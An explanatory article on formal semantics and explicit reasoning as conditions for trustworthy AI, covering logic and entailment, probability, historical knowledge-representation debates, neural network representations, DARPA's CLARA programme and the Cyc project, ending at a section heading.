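# Formal semantics and explicit reasoning as requirements for trustworthy AI

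## What formal semantics and explicit reasoning are

Formal semantics is a mathematical rule that defines the conditions under which each expression of a language is true. Explicit reasoning is reasoning whose premises, steps and conclusions are recorded as separate items, so that a person or a program can inspect them. Both ideas come from mathematical logic, and AI researchers debated them in the 1970s when working out how a computer should store knowledge. The debate has returned because the most capable AI systems of the 2020s are neural networks, which store what they have learned as numbers that no designer gave a meaning to. Some researchers hold that nobody should trust such a system in serious settings, such as hospitals or power stations, unless its representations have defined truth conditions and someone can check its inferences step by step. Others think this demand is excessive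 or would put the checks elsewhere.

### Syntax, semantics and entailment

Suppose a chemical plant has an alarm and an automatic shutdown, and an engineer writes "if alarm then shutdown" in a formal language. The syntax of the language is the set of rules for which strings of symbols count as sentences. Under these rules, "if alarm then shutdown" is a sentence but "then if shutdown" is not, and a person can apply them without knowing what an alarm is. The semantics is a separate set of rules for when a sentence is true or false.

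It does so by way of interpretations. In the simplest logic an interpretation is one assignment of "true" or "false" to each basic sentence. In first-order logic, which has names for objects and words for "every" and "some", an interpretation also supplies the objects and relations that the symbols stand for. (Logicians often call an interpretation a "model", which is unlucky for anyone who also has to discuss AI models.) Two basic sentences have four interpretations between them:

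| Alarm | Shutdown | If alarm then shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | true |
| true | false | false |
| false | true | true |
| false | false | true |

The two bottom rows tend to surprise people because an everyday "if" suggests some connection between the two events. The formal "if" claims only that there is never an alarm without a shutdown, so it is true whenever there is no alarm. Its truth depends only on whether each of its two parts is true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Logic* gives "necessarily" as an expression that doesn't work this way: "2 + 2 = 4" and "someone is reading an article in a philosophy encyclopedia" are both true, but only the first stays true with "necessarily" in front of it.

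Premises entail a conclusion when the conclusion is true in every interpretation in which the premises are true. The premises "if alarm then shutdown" and "alarm" are both true only in the top row, where the plant shuts down, so they entail "shutdown". The premises "if alarm then shutdown" and "shutdown" are both true in the top row and in the third, where there is a shutdown but no alarm (perhaps because an operator stopped the plant for maintenance). The third row is a counterexample, and one counterexample is enough to show that these premises do not entail "alarm".

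Entailment can settle a question even when knowledge is incomplete. *The Role of Logic in Knowledge Representation and Commonsense Reasoning* (Moore, 1982) describes three blocks in a row. The left one is green, the right one is blue, and the colour of the middle one is unknown. Is there a green block next to a block that isn't green? If the middle block is green, it is next to the blue one, and if it isn't, the green block on the left is next to it. So the answer is yes in every interpretation that fits the facts, although the facts don't determine which pair of blocks makes it so.

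### Proof, soundness and completeness

Checking every row soon becomes impractical. Thirty basic sentences have over a billion interpretations, and in first-order logic there are infinitely many. Logicians therefore use proofs. A proof is a finite sequence of sentences, each of which is an axiom, an assumption or the result of applying a stated rule to earlier lines. The proof of "shutdown" has three lines: the assumption "if alarm then shutdown", the assumption "alarm", and then "shutdown", by the rule that "Q" follows from "if P then Q" and "P". Checking the last line only requires comparing the three lines with the pattern in the rule. A proof checker is a program that makes such comparisons and accepts a proof only if every step follows the rules. It can be small because it doesn't have to find the proof.

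Rules about the shapes of sentences don't necessarily preserve truth. Someone could adopt the rule that from "if P then Q" and "Q" one may write "P", and a checker built for that rule would accept a proof that there was an alarm whenever there was a shutdown. An inference method is sound if it derives only what the premises entail, and this one isn't. It is complete if it can derive everything they entail. Either property is trivial to get alone, because a method that derives nothing is sound and one that derives every sentence is complete. First-order logic has methods that are both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* sums up the result as "all and only valid arguments are derivable". Kurt Gödel proved the harder half, completeness.

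The theorem guarantees that a proof exists whenever the premises entail the conclusion, but it puts no bound on the time needed to find one, and no procedure can recognise in every case that there is no proof. Moore recounts that in the late 1960s researchers tried general theorem-proving programs as universal problem-solvers, and the search grew exponentially or worse with the number of formulas in the problem. Soundness guarantees a true conclusion only if the premises are true. If someone has disconnected the relay between alarm and shutdown, the three-line proof is still valid even though the plant keeps running.

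### Probability as weight on possible worlds

Real alarms go off without cause and sometimes fail to go off, so an operator will often want degrees of belief. The semantics extends to these without much strain. Treat each interpretation as a way the world might be, and give each possible world a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. For an alarm and a fault in the plant, they might be:

| Possible world | Weight |
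|---|---|
| Alarm and fault | 0.08 |
| Alarm only | 0.02 |
| Fault only | 0.02 |
| Neither | 0.88 |

Nilsson, who worked out the scheme for AI in 1986, defines the probability of a sentence as the sum of the weights of the worlds in which it is true. The probability of "Alarm" is 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.10. The probability of a fault given an alarm is the weight of the worlds with both, divided by the weight of all worlds with an alarm, which is 0.08 / 0.10 = 0.8.

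That is a different quantity from the probability of the sentence "if alarm then fault". The sentence is false only in the "alarm only" world, so its probability is 0.98. Most of that probability comes from days with no alarm, when the sentence is true by default. An engineer who read 0.98 as the alarm's reliability would be badly misled, and the semantics exposes the mistake.

In this setting, entailment still constrains the probabilities of sentences. Suppose the engineer knows only that "alarm" has probability 0.10 and "if alarm then fault" has probability 0.98. The worlds in which at least one of these sentences is false have a total probability of at most 0.90 + 0.02 = 0.92, so the worlds in which both are true have a total probability of at least 0.08. The two sentences together entail "fault", so "fault" is true in all of those worlds and has a probability of at least 0.08. (Its actual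 probability is 0.10.) If both premises had probability 1, the same calculation would give the conclusion probability 1, as in ordinary entailment.

### Why AI researchers came to demand a semantics

In the early 1970s, many AI programs stored knowledge in notations their designers had invented. A popular kind was the semantic network, a diagram in which nodes stand for concepts and labelled links connect them. In *What's in a Link*, Woods (1975) complained that the designers had never settled what the links meant. His simplest example is a node with one link to TELEPHONE and another to BLACK. The node could stand for the concept of a black telephone, or it could be an assertion that telephones are black, in which case it is unclear whether that means all telephones or some.

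His example of a HEIGHT link shows how a link's meaning can drift without anyone deciding to change it. A link from JOHN to "6 feet" looks like a pointer to a value. To represent "John's height is greater than 6 feet", the obvious move is to put "greater than 6 feet" at the end of the link, which then points to a condition on the value instead of the value itself. "John's height is greater than Sue's" requires another change, because each height now needs its own node, with a relation between them. A human reader adjusts at each step, but the program has only the links and the procedures that process them. If the same link has three meanings, some of those procedures will draw false conclusions.

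Woods also found that logicians had good rules for working out the truth of a complex sentence from the truth of its parts, but mostly assumed that the simplest sentences, such as "snow is white", had truth conditions without stating them. To know what such a sentence means, a machine needs an effective way of deciding whether it is true. Woods proposed a procedure that returns "true" or "false" for a given situation, though he allowed that in some cases it would return neither.

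Patrick Hayes argued in *In Defence of Logic* (1977) that anyone who proposes a way of representing knowledge should explain what the representations mean, and that logic already provides such an explanation. McDermott (1978), in *Tarskian Semantics, or No Notation Without Denotation!*, turned this into a practice of asking what a symbol denotes, or whether a rule is true, before adding it. Alfred Tarski was the logician behind this style of semantics.

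One of McDermott's examples is a predicate for moving things, which is true if someone has ever transferred an object from one place to another. The rule "if someone transferred the object to this place, then it has at some time been at this place" is true under this definition. He then tries to express the idea that nothing moves unless someone moves it: if the object has been somewhere else, and nobody has ever transferred it to this place, then it has never been at this place. This rule is plausible but false. A crate built in a warehouse and then shipped to a port has been somewhere other than the warehouse, and nobody ever transferred it to the warehouse, but it was there. McDermott attributes the error to the notation, which has no way to refer to particular times. Without truth conditions for the predicate, the error would have surfaced only when a program drew an odd conclusion.

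McDermott found the same trouble in programs that people were using. The rules in AMORD, a rule-based reasoning program, had a clear meaning except where they involved the symbol SHOW, which marked something as a goal. He gave the example of an insurer with a rule that cancels John Doe's policy if anyone is interested in John Doe's health. A clerk asks whose health is bad. The question has a blank where a name would go, and because John Doe fits the blank, his policy is cancelled. McDermott judged KRL, a more elaborate notation, more harshly. He called it "a castle in air" and noted that nobody could tell whether two of its expressions conflicted.

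McDermott argued that people have to understand a program, even if it works, because no practical program is ever finished. Experts will go on adding rules, and they need some assurance that a correct new rule won't undermine the correct old ones. This seems the strongest of his reasons to methodical readers, and it applies to any system that people keep changing after they start using it.

Even supporters of logic disagreed about how much followed from the demand for formal semantics. Moore argued that to know anything is to rule out some ways the world might be, so any notation for knowledge must have truth conditions. Allen Newell, a founder of the field, accepted logic as a tool for analysing what a machine knows but not as the medium in which it should reason, whereas Moore wanted it for both. McDermott had treated the semantics as a tool for researchers, not as something to build into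 a robot. By the time of *A critique of pure reason* (McDermott, 1987), he had come to doubt the larger programme of writing common sense down in first-order logic, because it depended on too much of human inference being deductive, though that doubt is compatible with wanting to know what a notation means.

### What the numbers in a neural network stand for

A neural network takes in a list of numbers, such as pixel brightnesses or codes for words, and passes it through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the products and applies a fixed function to the total. Each layer passes its results to the next, and the last layer gives the output. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) describes supervised learning as a process in which a learning algorithm receives labelled examples and produces a hypothesis for labelling new ones. A language model is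 a very large network that learns to predict the next word in a sequence. Training repeatedly compares the network's output with the desired output and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The numbers that the inner layers compute are the learned representation.

This procedure does not determine what those numbers denote, because the error depends only on the output. For example, a network trained to predict faults at the plant from its sensor readings might have an inner unit that takes a high value shortly before most faults. The unit could stand for an approaching fault, for high temperature, or for the night shift, when most of the recorded faults happened to occur. If the three always occurred together in the training data, the training error gives no reason to prefer one interpretation to another. The scale of the numbers is also arbitrary, since doubling a unit's output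 and halving the weights the next layer applies to it leaves every prediction unchanged.

The numbers in a trained network must carry information about faults, or the predictions would fail, and researchers can search the network for patterns that match human concepts. But such a match is an empirical finding that may not hold for the next unusual input, whereas a truth condition in a logic holds by definition. KRL's designers could at least have written a semantics for their symbols, since they had chosen them, but nobody chose the symbols in a trained network.

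Representations can have a semantics without being written by hand. Russell points out that people can learn well-defined representations from data, as they do in science. Whether a network's learned symbols can come to mean what a logic assumes they mean is a separate and harder question.

### Explicit reasoning and computation inside the weights

The contrast between the two ways of reaching a conclusion is clearest when both do the same task. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez et al., 2026), a survey of systems that combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning, gives the example of predicting missing relations in knowledge graphs, which are databases of entities and relations. A missing relation might be that a certain drug might treat a certain symptom. One family of methods turns every entity into a list of numbers and uses these lists to compute a similarity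 score, from which it predicts relations. Another, which includes the program AnyBURL, learns rules from the graph and applies them. The second kind of system can explain a prediction by producing the rule and the facts that triggered it, while the first can produce only a similarity score.

The rule could still be a bad one, because learning from examples is inductive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* gives the standard warning that a thousand white swans make it likely, but do not guarantee, that all swans are white. Because the rule is explicit, though, a pharmacologist can inspect it and dispute it.

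Chiatti and colleagues treat the difference between implicit reasoning by similarity and formal reasoning as a matter of degree. Language models that write a short program for an interpreter to run, for example, fall in between. The survey puts representations on a similar scale, from the hidden numbers of a network to symbols with an unambiguous semantics. A drawback of symbolic representations is that people often have to specify them by hand.

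A system can have either explicit reasoning or formal semantics without the other. A language model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes before its answer, records steps in ordinary language, where no mathematical rule fixes what each sentence means. The written steps also may not be the ones that produced the answer. A circuit that shuts the plant down whenever the alarm line is live has exact truth conditions for its two wires but records no steps. Verifiable inference, in which a separate procedure checks each step against stated rules, needs recorded steps. It also needs formal semantics if the check is to show anything about truth, because the soundness of the rules depends on the semantics.

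### Checking one inference and verifying a system

When a proof checker accepts the three-line proof, it shows only that this conclusion follows from these premises, and a later conclusion will need its own proof. Verifying a system means establishing something about everything it may do, for every input it could receive. Chiatti and colleagues give as a typical specification that the system must never enter an unsafe state. If the plant's controller reads thirty on-off sensors, this specification covers more than a billion combinations of readings, even without counting the different orders in which they could arrive, while checking one run covers a single case.

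Automated reasoning, software that derives or checks conclusions by the rules of a logic, can cover every case at once by proving a general statement about a design. Russell describes verifying chip designs this way before production as routine. Neural networks are much harder to verify. Some techniques can show that a network's output stays within bounds or does not jump when the input changes slightly, but according to Chiatti and colleagues, the guarantees often rest on simplified assumptions or require a lot of computation.

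A system may fail its specification even if all its inferences are valid. McDermott distinguished the inferences that a set of rules allows from those that a program makes. The plant's controller might have sound rules and premises that entail "shutdown", but keep deriving other true statements until it is too late. A proof checker would find nothing to reject, because an inference the program never made has no proof to check.

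## The argument that trustworthy AI requires formal semantics

Before the owners of the chemical plant hand its shutdown system to an AI controller, they will want some assurance that it works. Some researchers think they cannot have enough of it if the controller reasons in a medium without truth conditions. These researchers tend to give parts of the argument and leave the rest to the reader. In full it runs roughly like this:

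1. Where mistakes are very costly, an AI system needs more assurance than testing can provide.
2. Assurance of that kind requires a check that the system's conclusions follow from known premises.
3. "Follows" has a definite meaning only relative to a semantics.
4. The learned representations of a neural network have no semantics.

The conclusion is that nobody should rely on a system that reasons with learned representations where mistakes are very costly.

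### How good the premises are

The case against relying on tests is partly statistical. If the controller handles 3,000 randomly chosen test cases without an error, an engineer can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about one in a thousand, because a worse controller would have less than a 5% chance of passing them all. But at that rate, a controller that makes a decision every second could still make 86 errors a day. Lowering the bound to one in a billion would take three billion tests without an error. The calculation is also valid only if the plant keeps producing the same mix of cases. That is risky to assume with neural networks. Russell notes that deep learning systems often fail to generalise robustly and are prone to pick up accidental regularities in their training data.

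Checking a system's reasoning could cover cases that nobody tested, because a sound rule never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. But engineers have other sources of assurance. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) argues that no single mode of reasoning suffices for a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for its purpose. Deduction can establish formal bounds, statistics can quantify confidence in observed behaviour, and analogy with earlier systems can provide a starting point for a new case. The people who write the case must still state which kind of reasoning supports each claim and on what assumptions, so the argument about the system is explicit even if the system's own reasoning isn't. This position seems more plausible than requiring deduction alone, which would leave no room for test results.

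The argument's strongest claim is that the idea of one statement following from another needs a semantics, because without one nobody could show that a proof checker's rules are sound. The claim that learned representations lack a semantics is less certain. Ordinary training gives the numbers in these representations no truth conditions, but a different kind of training might, or researchers might work out afterwards what the numbers stand for.

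### Where the rival positions part from the argument

The argument also needs an unstated premise, that the check must apply to the reasoning inside the network. Suppose a neural network proposes a shutdown sequence in a formal language, and a checker proves from a description of the plant that the sequence keeps the pressure within limits. All four stated premises could be true, and the plant's owners could still have good grounds for using the sequence without knowing what any unit inside the network denotes. People who let networks work freely and check the outputs formally can accept the four stated premises and reject the unstated one.

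Some researchers accept the argument, build the whole system on a formal language and keep learned representations out of the reasoning. Others, who train networks jointly with logic, agree that a semantics is necessary but expect training to give learned representations one. A third group would earn trust without formal semantics, and denies that assurance requires checking which conclusions follow from which premises. Hospitals, for example, rely on surgeons' qualifications, supervision and records of past operations, although nobody has a formal semantics for a surgeon's brain.

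### How much of the system needs a semantics

The claim that trustworthy AI requires formal semantics can be more or less demanding. The most demanding version requires everything the system reasons with to have truth conditions. If the system controls an industrial plant, for example, an engineer can then ask what a given state of the controller represents about the plant and whether the next state follows from it. A weaker version covers only the outputs. When the controller reports "valve 3 is closed", the report has an exact meaning, however the controller arrived at it. The weakest version requires truth conditions only for the specification. "The pressure never exceeds 8 bar" is true or false of any run of the plant, whether the controller is a logic program, a neural network or a human operator.

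*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) shows that giving outputs a semantics takes more than agreeing on a format. Suppose a network watching the plant through a camera reports that valve 3 is closed, with a confidence of 0.9. If the planning software receives only "valve 3 is closed", it will use this as a premise, and its proofs, though valid, will occasionally lead to disaster because the premise is false. The paper proposes an interface with its own semantics, which prevents later components from treating uncertain predictions as facts. The description of the interface should also reflect how the network's behaviour varies with its surroundings, such as when there is steam in front of the camera. Engineers would need to revise this description whenever the model, the training data or the operating conditions changed.

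Agreeing to a formal specification is easy, but someone then has to show that the system meets it. Chiatti and colleagues describe two ways to do this for neural networks. Engineers can verify the network after training, which is difficult for the reasons already given, or they can build the requirement into its architecture, for example with a final layer that assigns zero probability to any output that may violate a constraint. The layer works only if the network's numerical outputs have meanings, because the constraint is about valves and pumps. So requiring semantics in the specification tends to mean requiring it in the outputs too. Chiatti and colleagues also argue that neural systems have inherent limits as sources of assurance, and that symbolic methods will therefore remain essential. Even if they are right, it doesn't follow that the network's internal states need truth conditions.

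### Russell's reasons and "well-founded" AI

In 2022 Russell predicted that within a decade AI would probably swing back from end-to-end deep learning towards modular systems with well-defined semantics, built on logic and probability theory. Deep learning would connect these systems to raw perceptual data. He acknowledged that many of his colleagues disagreed, and gave six reasons:

1. Deep learning has performance problems, such as unreliable generalisation and a need for far more training data than a person needs.
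2. These problems may contribute to the failure of flagship projects such as self-driving cars.
3. There are gains in rigour, transparency and modularity when people can analyse a system as having knowledge and reasoning with it.
4. Circuits, including neural networks, are limited in their ability to express general knowledge.
5. A system needs prior knowledge to generalise robustly from a few examples.
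6. It would be enormously useful to improve a system by supplying knowledge instead of training data.

The sentence "every valve must be closed before maintenance" covers any number of valves. A simple circuit with one input per valve has to repeat the rule for each valve, and it has no input for valves added later.

Only the reason about rigour and transparency bears directly on trust. The others are mostly about performance, so an opponent could answer them by building a better network. Progress in neural networks since 2022 therefore counts against much of the forecast, but it has little effect on the argument about assurance.

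Russell wants "well-founded" AI, meaning that we can rigorously understand how it works, what it knows, what it wants and what it will do. Understanding what a system knows most plainly requires a semantics, because a belief without truth conditions can't be correct or incorrect. Understanding what it will do requires more than a semantics, since valid reasoning can still come too late. As for what the system wants, much of Russell's essay is about how rarely people can specify an objective completely and correctly, and he proposes machines that remain uncertain about the true objective. A formal semantics would make clear what objective a machine is pursuing, but that objective could still be wrong.

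### The sixteen requirements of Lenat and Marcus

Doug Lenat founded Cyc, a project to write common sense in logic, and Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist who criticizes deep learning. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) complained that language models are built to give plausible answers instead of correct ones. A physician who asked ChatGPT for a source received a convincing reference to a journal article that didn't exist. ChatGPT also said that Romeo commits suicide at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, and then that there was no way to know whether he dies during the play.

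Such examples date quickly, but the complaint that users cannot trace a surprising answer is more durable. Lenat and Marcus propose software that deduces answers from curated facts and rules of thumb. Its full line of reasoning would always be available, and an auditor could look up the source of the knowledge behind each step.

Their list of what a trustworthy general AI needs has 16 items, which fall into roughly five groups:

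| Group | Capabilities |
|---|---|
| Ways of reasoning | Deduction; induction; analogy; abduction (inferring the best explanation) |
| Expressing complex statements | Quantifiers such as "every" and "some"; modal expressions such as "believes that"; contexts |
| Exceptions and disagreement | Defeasibility (revising conclusions when new information arrives); arguments for and against |
| Understanding itself and others | Explanation; knowledge about its own knowledge; theory of mind (a picture of what other people know and care about) |
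| Working in practice | Explicit ethics; sufficient speed; sufficient language and embodiment; broad and deep knowledge |

Under Lenat and Marcus's standard for explanation, someone who keeps asking "why is that?" should eventually reach first principles and given facts, and every item along the way should have a known source. They concede that people rarely hold each other to this standard, but point out that we expect it in science and in important decisions about health or money.

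Their example for quantifiers shows how a formal semantics can prevent a false inference. "Every Swede has a king" and "every Swede has a mother" have the same grammar, but all Swedes have the same king, and they don't all have the same mother. A system that confused the two readings could conclude that all Swedes are siblings. A logical language distinguishes them by the order of "there is" and "for each".

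Formal semantics contributes much less to some of the other items, such as theory of mind, and can reduce speed. Lenat and Marcus admit that inference becomes far too slow in a logic expressive enough to represent everything that can be said in English, though they claim that Cyc has ways around this. Analogy and abduction, like induction, can lead from true premises to a false conclusion, and an auditor disputing such a conclusion relies mainly on the record of the steps. Lenat and Marcus recommend a hybrid of language models and formal reasoning, so they do not rule out learned representations.

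### CLARA

In February 2026 DARPA, the US military's research agency, invited proposals for a programme that applies the argument to engineering. Its manager, Grosof (2026), defines assurance in *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)* as "verifiability with strong explainability". He calls a system verifiable if software automatically proves its outputs correct, in a logic that gives the system's components a shared meaning. This is narrower than verifying everything the system may do.

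According to DARPA's *CLARA* (2026), the dominant approach in industry is to tack specialised reasoning components onto a language model or a similar system, which typically provides weak assurance. DARPA's *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026) explains that the learned model in a tacked-on design often sends requests to an external reasoning system. DARPA instead wants logic "in the guts" of the model, so that both its training and its inferences are based on automated reasoning.

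This worry has some merit. A theorem prover that receives requests from a language model can show only that an answer follows from the premises the language model wrote. If those premises leave out the disconnected relay between alarm and shutdown, the proof will still succeed. But logic built into a network would also need correct premises. When a prospective bidder asked who would connect the outputs of learned components to the symbols of the logic, DARPA replied only that the bidders' techniques "could" address this. The claim that tacked-on reasoning is insufficient therefore looks more like a conjecture than a finding, and CLARA might help to settle it.

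Grosof's slides set these targets for the teams that develop the new methods:

| Measure | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiability | Full | Full |
| Error rate | No worse than the state of the art | No worse than the state of the art |
| Reliability on combined tasks | Better than the state of the art | Better than the state of the art |
| Kinds of component in one system | At least one learned and one logical | At least two learned and one logical |
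| Computing time | Polynomial for inference | Polynomial for inference and training |
| Training data needed | No target | Less than the state of the art |

Explanations must also be hierarchical, with each part breaking down into at most ten smaller ones, so that a compliance officer with no training in logic can follow them. Polynomial time means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size, which rules out methods whose running time doubles with each additional fact.

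Grosof illustrates how this might be possible with a probability distribution over 600 formulas. In general, such a distribution needs 2^600 numbers, more than 10^180. If the formulas fall into 60 independent clusters of ten, each cluster needs 2^10 = 1,024 numbers, so 61,440 are enough. This reduction depends on the clusters being independent. If a fault in one cluster makes a fault in another more likely, the smaller distribution will give wrong probabilities, and a correct proof based on it will reproduce them. Another bidder asked what happens when nobody knows the structure in advance. DARPA answered that learning the structure is one of the programme's technical challenges, and denied that this must make the problem intractable again.

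Grosof has some evidence that explicit rules can work well. In a 2015 pilot, his rule-based system checked compliance with Regulation W, a US banking rule. He reports that it was about 1,000 times faster than the essentially manual state of the art, with a false alarm rate about 100 times lower. These are his own figures for his own system, and the premises of a banking regulation are already in words, unlike the contents of a camera image.

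It is too early to say how CLARA will do. An amendment from DARPA (2026) set 16 June 2026 as the target date for awards and 22 June as the expected start, but there seem to be no public announcements of awards or results as of October 2026. The first phase lasts 15 months, so it would end in September 2027 if it started on time. Each award is worth at most $2 million over the two phases.

DARPA has not always defined trust this way. Alvaro Velasquez, who managed its earlier programme on combining neural and symbolic methods, informally described trust as confidence in a system's ability "to perform an underspecified task" (DARPA, 2023). A proof needs a definite statement, which an underspecified task doesn't fully provide. CLARA's definition is therefore easier to test, though Velasquez's is probably closer to what people mean when they say they trust a colleague.

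### McDermott's objection

The most awkward criticism of the argument came from a former advocate. McDermott (1987) had co-written a textbook based on Patrick Hayes's project to express common sense in logic. He reported, "with special pain", that the project had progressed slowly because much less reasoning is even approximately deductive than its supporters had assumed. In one of his examples, we see an empty soda cup and infer that somebody probably drank the soda, but the empty cup doesn't entail this, since the soda could have gone down the sink.

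If few useful conclusions follow deductively from what a system knows, a checker that accepts only deductive conclusions will reject most of what makes the system useful. This is a serious problem if every step inside the plant's controller must be a valid inference. It matters much less if the only proof required is that the final shutdown sequence respects the pressure limit, because the controller can then find the sequence by guesswork.

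Doyle (1987), in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, largely agreed with McDermott that deduction fails as a theory of thinking. Infinitely many conclusions follow from any set of beliefs, and most are useless ("the alarm is on or it is Tuesday"). An agent has to choose which to draw, and the choice depends on what it wants as well as what it believes. But Doyle thought designers still need to say exactly what their programs represent. He thought McDermott had given up too quickly on specifying programs formally before writing them, and he wanted to extend that practice from beliefs to preferences and plans.

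John McCarthy, a founder of AI and a leading advocate of logic, saw the paper before it was published and conceded less. In *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason*, McCarthy (1986) granted that the inference from the soda cup involves something other than deduction but insisted that deduction is an essential part of it. He similarly held that, within a simplified picture of a situation, a planner does something very like proving that a plan will work, while other kinds of reasoning help to determine whether the picture is adequate.

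McCarthy also defended logics that allow exceptions. In ordinary deduction, adding a premise never removes a conclusion, a property that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* calls monotony. Everyday reasoning lacks this property. For example, an operator who hears the alarm concludes that there is a fault, but withdraws that conclusion on learning that technicians are testing the alarm. Researchers call such reasoning defeasible, and by 1987 they had several logics for it, including one by McDermott and Doyle themselves.

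McCarthy's own version, circumscription, presumes that a situation is as free of abnormalities as the known facts allow, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* explains. Suppose there is an alarm, and the rule is "if there is an alarm and nothing abnormal, there is a fault". Three interpretations fit these premises: nothing abnormal with a fault, something abnormal with a fault, and something abnormal without a fault. Because the third has no fault, the premises don't entail one. Circumscription considers only the least abnormal interpretation, which is the first, so it concludes that there is a fault. If the operator then learns that something is abnormal, only the second and third interpretations remain, and the conclusion no longer follows. "Follows" still has an exact definition, but a conclusion that follows from true premises may be false.

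These logics had trouble with simple stories. In one that McCarthy mentions as the "Fred's death" problem, someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at Fred. The default rule is that things stay as they are. The expected outcome has one exception to this rule, Fred's death. But another outcome also has only one exception: the gun becomes unloaded during the wait, and Fred survives. Early formalisms gave no way to choose between the two outcomes. McCarthy replied that his group had already produced two formalisms that did, by giving earlier events suitable priority. He predicted that anyone who devised a new formalism for general common-sense knowledge would end up reintroducing most of logic.

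*Beyond Natural Language* (2026) presents Lara, a formal language for scientific claims in which an argument can combine deductive and defeasible steps. For a deductive step, the system sends the proof obligation to suitable software, such as a program for exact arithmetic. The checker rejects a defeasible step unless the researcher uses an approved pattern of argument and answers its standard critical questions, such as whether a trial was randomised. Other researchers can attack the conclusion, the evidence or the inference between them. The checker then works out whether each claim is justified, defeated, contested or without a complete argument. Software can therefore check reasoning that isn't deductive, but "justified" means only that the claim has survived the recorded challenges.

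The probabilistic reply turns uncertain reasoning into deduction about probabilities. In the plant with the fallible alarm, "fault" doesn't follow from "alarm", but the four weights do entail that the probability of a fault given an alarm is 0.8. Cheeseman's *In Defense of Probability* had already argued that probability theory, correctly used, is sufficient for reasoning under uncertainty. It treated probabilities as measures of belief, because treating them as frequencies would drastically restrict their use. A checker can confirm the division that gives 0.8, but not whether the weights were reasonable beliefs.

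DARPA has faced the same difficulty. Grosof's example of a built-in safeguard is a rule against targeting anything too close to a school bus. One prospective bidder objected that probabilistic reasoning gives guarantees only when the learned components produce well-calibrated probabilities. The bidder asked how probable it must be that terrorists are using a school before a school bus may be within the target. DARPA answered that systems should also supply information about their probabilities, such as upper and lower bounds. These bounds help if they are right, but someone has to establish them, which for a learned component will probably require testing.

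## Systems that reason in a formal language from end to end

A designer who keeps learned representations out of the reasoning doesn't have to guess what a network's numbers mean. Every conclusion then has to follow, by stated rules, from sentences with truth conditions. Cyc is the largest attempt to build common-sense reasoning this way. Probabilistic programs apply the same approach to uncertain situations by defining the probability of each possible world.

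### Cyc's language and its contexts

Lenat started Cyc in 1984. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Wolfram (2023) describes the plan as encoding knowledge in statements of logic and finding ways to piece them together into conclusions. He thinks Aristotle and Leibniz would have found the concept familiar.

The first version of Cyc used a simple notation like today's knowledge graphs. By the late 1980s the team had replaced it with CycL, a higher-order language. First-order logic can express "every valve has an operator". CycL can also express statements about relations and about other statements, such as "the operator believes that valve 3 is closed". Lenat and Marcus argue that people talk this way all the time. In one of their examples, Putin wants the US to worry that China will blockade Taiwan soon after American tanks arrive in Ukraine. This doesn't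 imply that there will be a blockade, so the language has to distinguish what someone wants or fears from what is true.

Every sentence in Cyc belongs to a context, so Cyc can state that Jedi exist in the Star Wars context and that none exist in the real-world context without contradicting itself. In ordinary logic a contradiction entails everything, because a counterexample is an interpretation that makes all the premises true and the conclusion false, and no interpretation makes contradictory premises all true. A knowledge base that put both claims about Jedi in one context would entail any unrelated claim, such as that a chemical plant is on fire.

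Contexts also keep sentences short, since a rule in the 2023 context doesn't need to mention the year. But if "P" is true in one context and "if P then Q" in another, Cyc needs further rules to determine where "Q" holds. By 2023 about 10,000 contexts had names, and Cyc could build others by combining them.

### From a question to an audited answer

Lenat and Marcus give the example of a person who sees their daughter take her first step. Is the person smiling? The description of the scene, in logic, states that there is a person, a daughter and a walking event, that the person sees the event, and that the daughter has never walked before. Six common-sense rules then lead to the answer:

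| Step | Conclusion | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The parent loves the daughter | A daughter is a child; people love their children |
| 2 | The parent knows that the daughter is walking | Someone who sees an event knows who is doing what |
| 3 | The daughter has accomplished something significant | She has never walked before; a first step is a significant accomplishment |
| 4 | The parent is happy | Steps 1 to 3; people are happy to find out that someone they love has accomplished something significant |
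| 5 | The parent is smiling | Step 4; people smile when something makes them happy |

The method in the example finds this chain indirectly. It adds "the parent isn't smiling" to the premises and combines sentences two at a time. For instance, "a daughter is a child" and "people love their children" combine into "people love their daughters". The method continues until it has derived both a sentence and its negation. The other premises are given, so the added one must be false, and the parent is smiling.

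If a user asks why, the system shows the chain of reasoning with its sources. Templates turn the formal sentences into stilted but readable English. An auditor who knows that some parents cry on such occasions can dispute the last rule directly.

The steps are valid, but the rules are true only by default, so Lenat and Marcus call the result a strong argument instead of a proof. They consider it extremely likely that the parent is smiling, but warn that errors can creep into long chains. They report that Cyc often produces arguments a hundred steps long. If each step used a new rule that holds 99% of the time, and the exceptions were independent, all hundred rules would hold in only about 37% of cases (0.99^100). The conclusion might still be true in some of the other cases, and many steps in a real argument don't depend on a new default. Even so, finding every step plausible isn't enough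 for an auditor to show that the conclusion is plausible.

Because of the defaults, Cyc can often find arguments on both sides of a question, so it gathers them all and applies further rules to choose between them. Suppose most Spaniards mainly speak Spanish at home, most residents of Vitoria mainly speak Basque, and Fred is a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria. Cyc chooses the argument about Vitoria because it is more specific, and concludes that Fred mainly speaks Basque. If the premise about Vitoria were out of date, Cyc would give the wrong answer, but a reader could at least see from the record which premise to check.

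### Why Cyc has over a thousand reasoners

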